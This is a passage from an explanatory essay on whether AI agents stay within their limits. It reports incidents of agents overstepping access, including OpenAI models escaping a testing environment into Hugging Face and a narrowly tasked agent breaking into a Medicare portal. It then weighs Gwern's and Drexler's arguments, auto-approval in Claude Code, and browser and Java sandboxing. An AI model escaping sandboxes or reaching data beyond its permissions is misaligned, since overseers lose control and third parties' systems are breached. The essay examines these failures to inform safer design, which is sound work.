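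ABC News also mentions an attack in which OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. An escape means that an intended boundary either broke or had an opening from the start. Repairing a broken boundary means finding a bug, while closing an opening may mean giving up a connection that some legitimate task needs.

Incidents like these cannot show how often limits fail. When a limit works, an agent usually receives an error and does something else, and nobody writes a report. Before it reached the Medicare portal, the same agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The public knows about that attempt only because the agent later succeeded elsewhere. OpenAI documented the breach almost two months after it happened, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The tiny rate found by dividing the known incidents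 by that total would mean little without a count of the runs that had network access or met any obstacle. The company also did the review itself, so outsiders cannot tell what it missed.

### Whether usefulness erodes limits

A limit that makes a product less useful may not last. Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could work as a tool, much as Google Maps suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such tools will lose out to agents that act on their own.

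Part of the argument is economic and rests on Amdahl's law. If a person's review takes a share s of the total time, making everything else faster can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/s. Suppose a task takes an hour, including six minutes for approvals. Once the AI does the other 54 minutes of work in six, approvals make up half the total time, and further improvements in the AI can at most double the speed. So the owner gains more from removing the person as the AI improves. Gwern also expects people who rely on an AI to check it less and to lose the skill of doing so.

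Gwern argues further that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to examine or which experiment to run. An agent can also do everything a tool can, by not acting, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has learned when not to act. The comparison covers only performance, so a buyer who expects an occasional disastrous action may still prefer the tool. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents.

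In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects AI to become generally useful through many systems with bounded tasks. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, combines separate components for vision, planning and speech. AI can also develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover any task without being a single agent with goals of its own. Drexler accepts that agents are useful but treats them as one kind of product among others. He also argues that people can guide and monitor such systems without taking part in every step, and that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions over to AI.

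The history of Claude Code fits Gwern's prediction about human review. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for most non-enterprise users in August. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more code changes, though the most productive developers may also have been the most eager to switch. Auto mode remained optional for enterprise customers, so the pressure did not affect all customers equally.

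Browsers show that useful systems do not always lose their limits. Chrome added a restriction that used more memory and took years of work, and kept it on by default. The restriction stops one process from reading another's memory and requires no human approval, so Amdahl's law hardly applies. Java is an intermediate case. Developers who could not work out which permissions to grant often granted them all, but Oracle now directs them to outside sandboxes, which are easier to use. Limits seem most at risk when a person must approve each action or maintain a long list.

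The record also supports part of Drexler's view. A modern browser can run almost any application even though each of its page processes has narrow access. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but approve nearly all of its individual requests. Some users may only have preferred another method, but the rejections suggest that people still make the larger decisions after they stop checking each step.

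Giving a system a narrow task does not by itself limit what it can do. The Medicare agent's assignment was narrow enough to fit Drexler's idea of a service, and it still broke into a government portal. Drexler concedes that services working together might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that people may deliberately build agents with open-ended goals. Java's permissions had a simpler version of the first problem, since operations that were safe individually could be unsafe together. Dividing an assistant into services therefore limits its actions only if each service's permissions are as narrow as its task and someone has checked what the services can do in combination.
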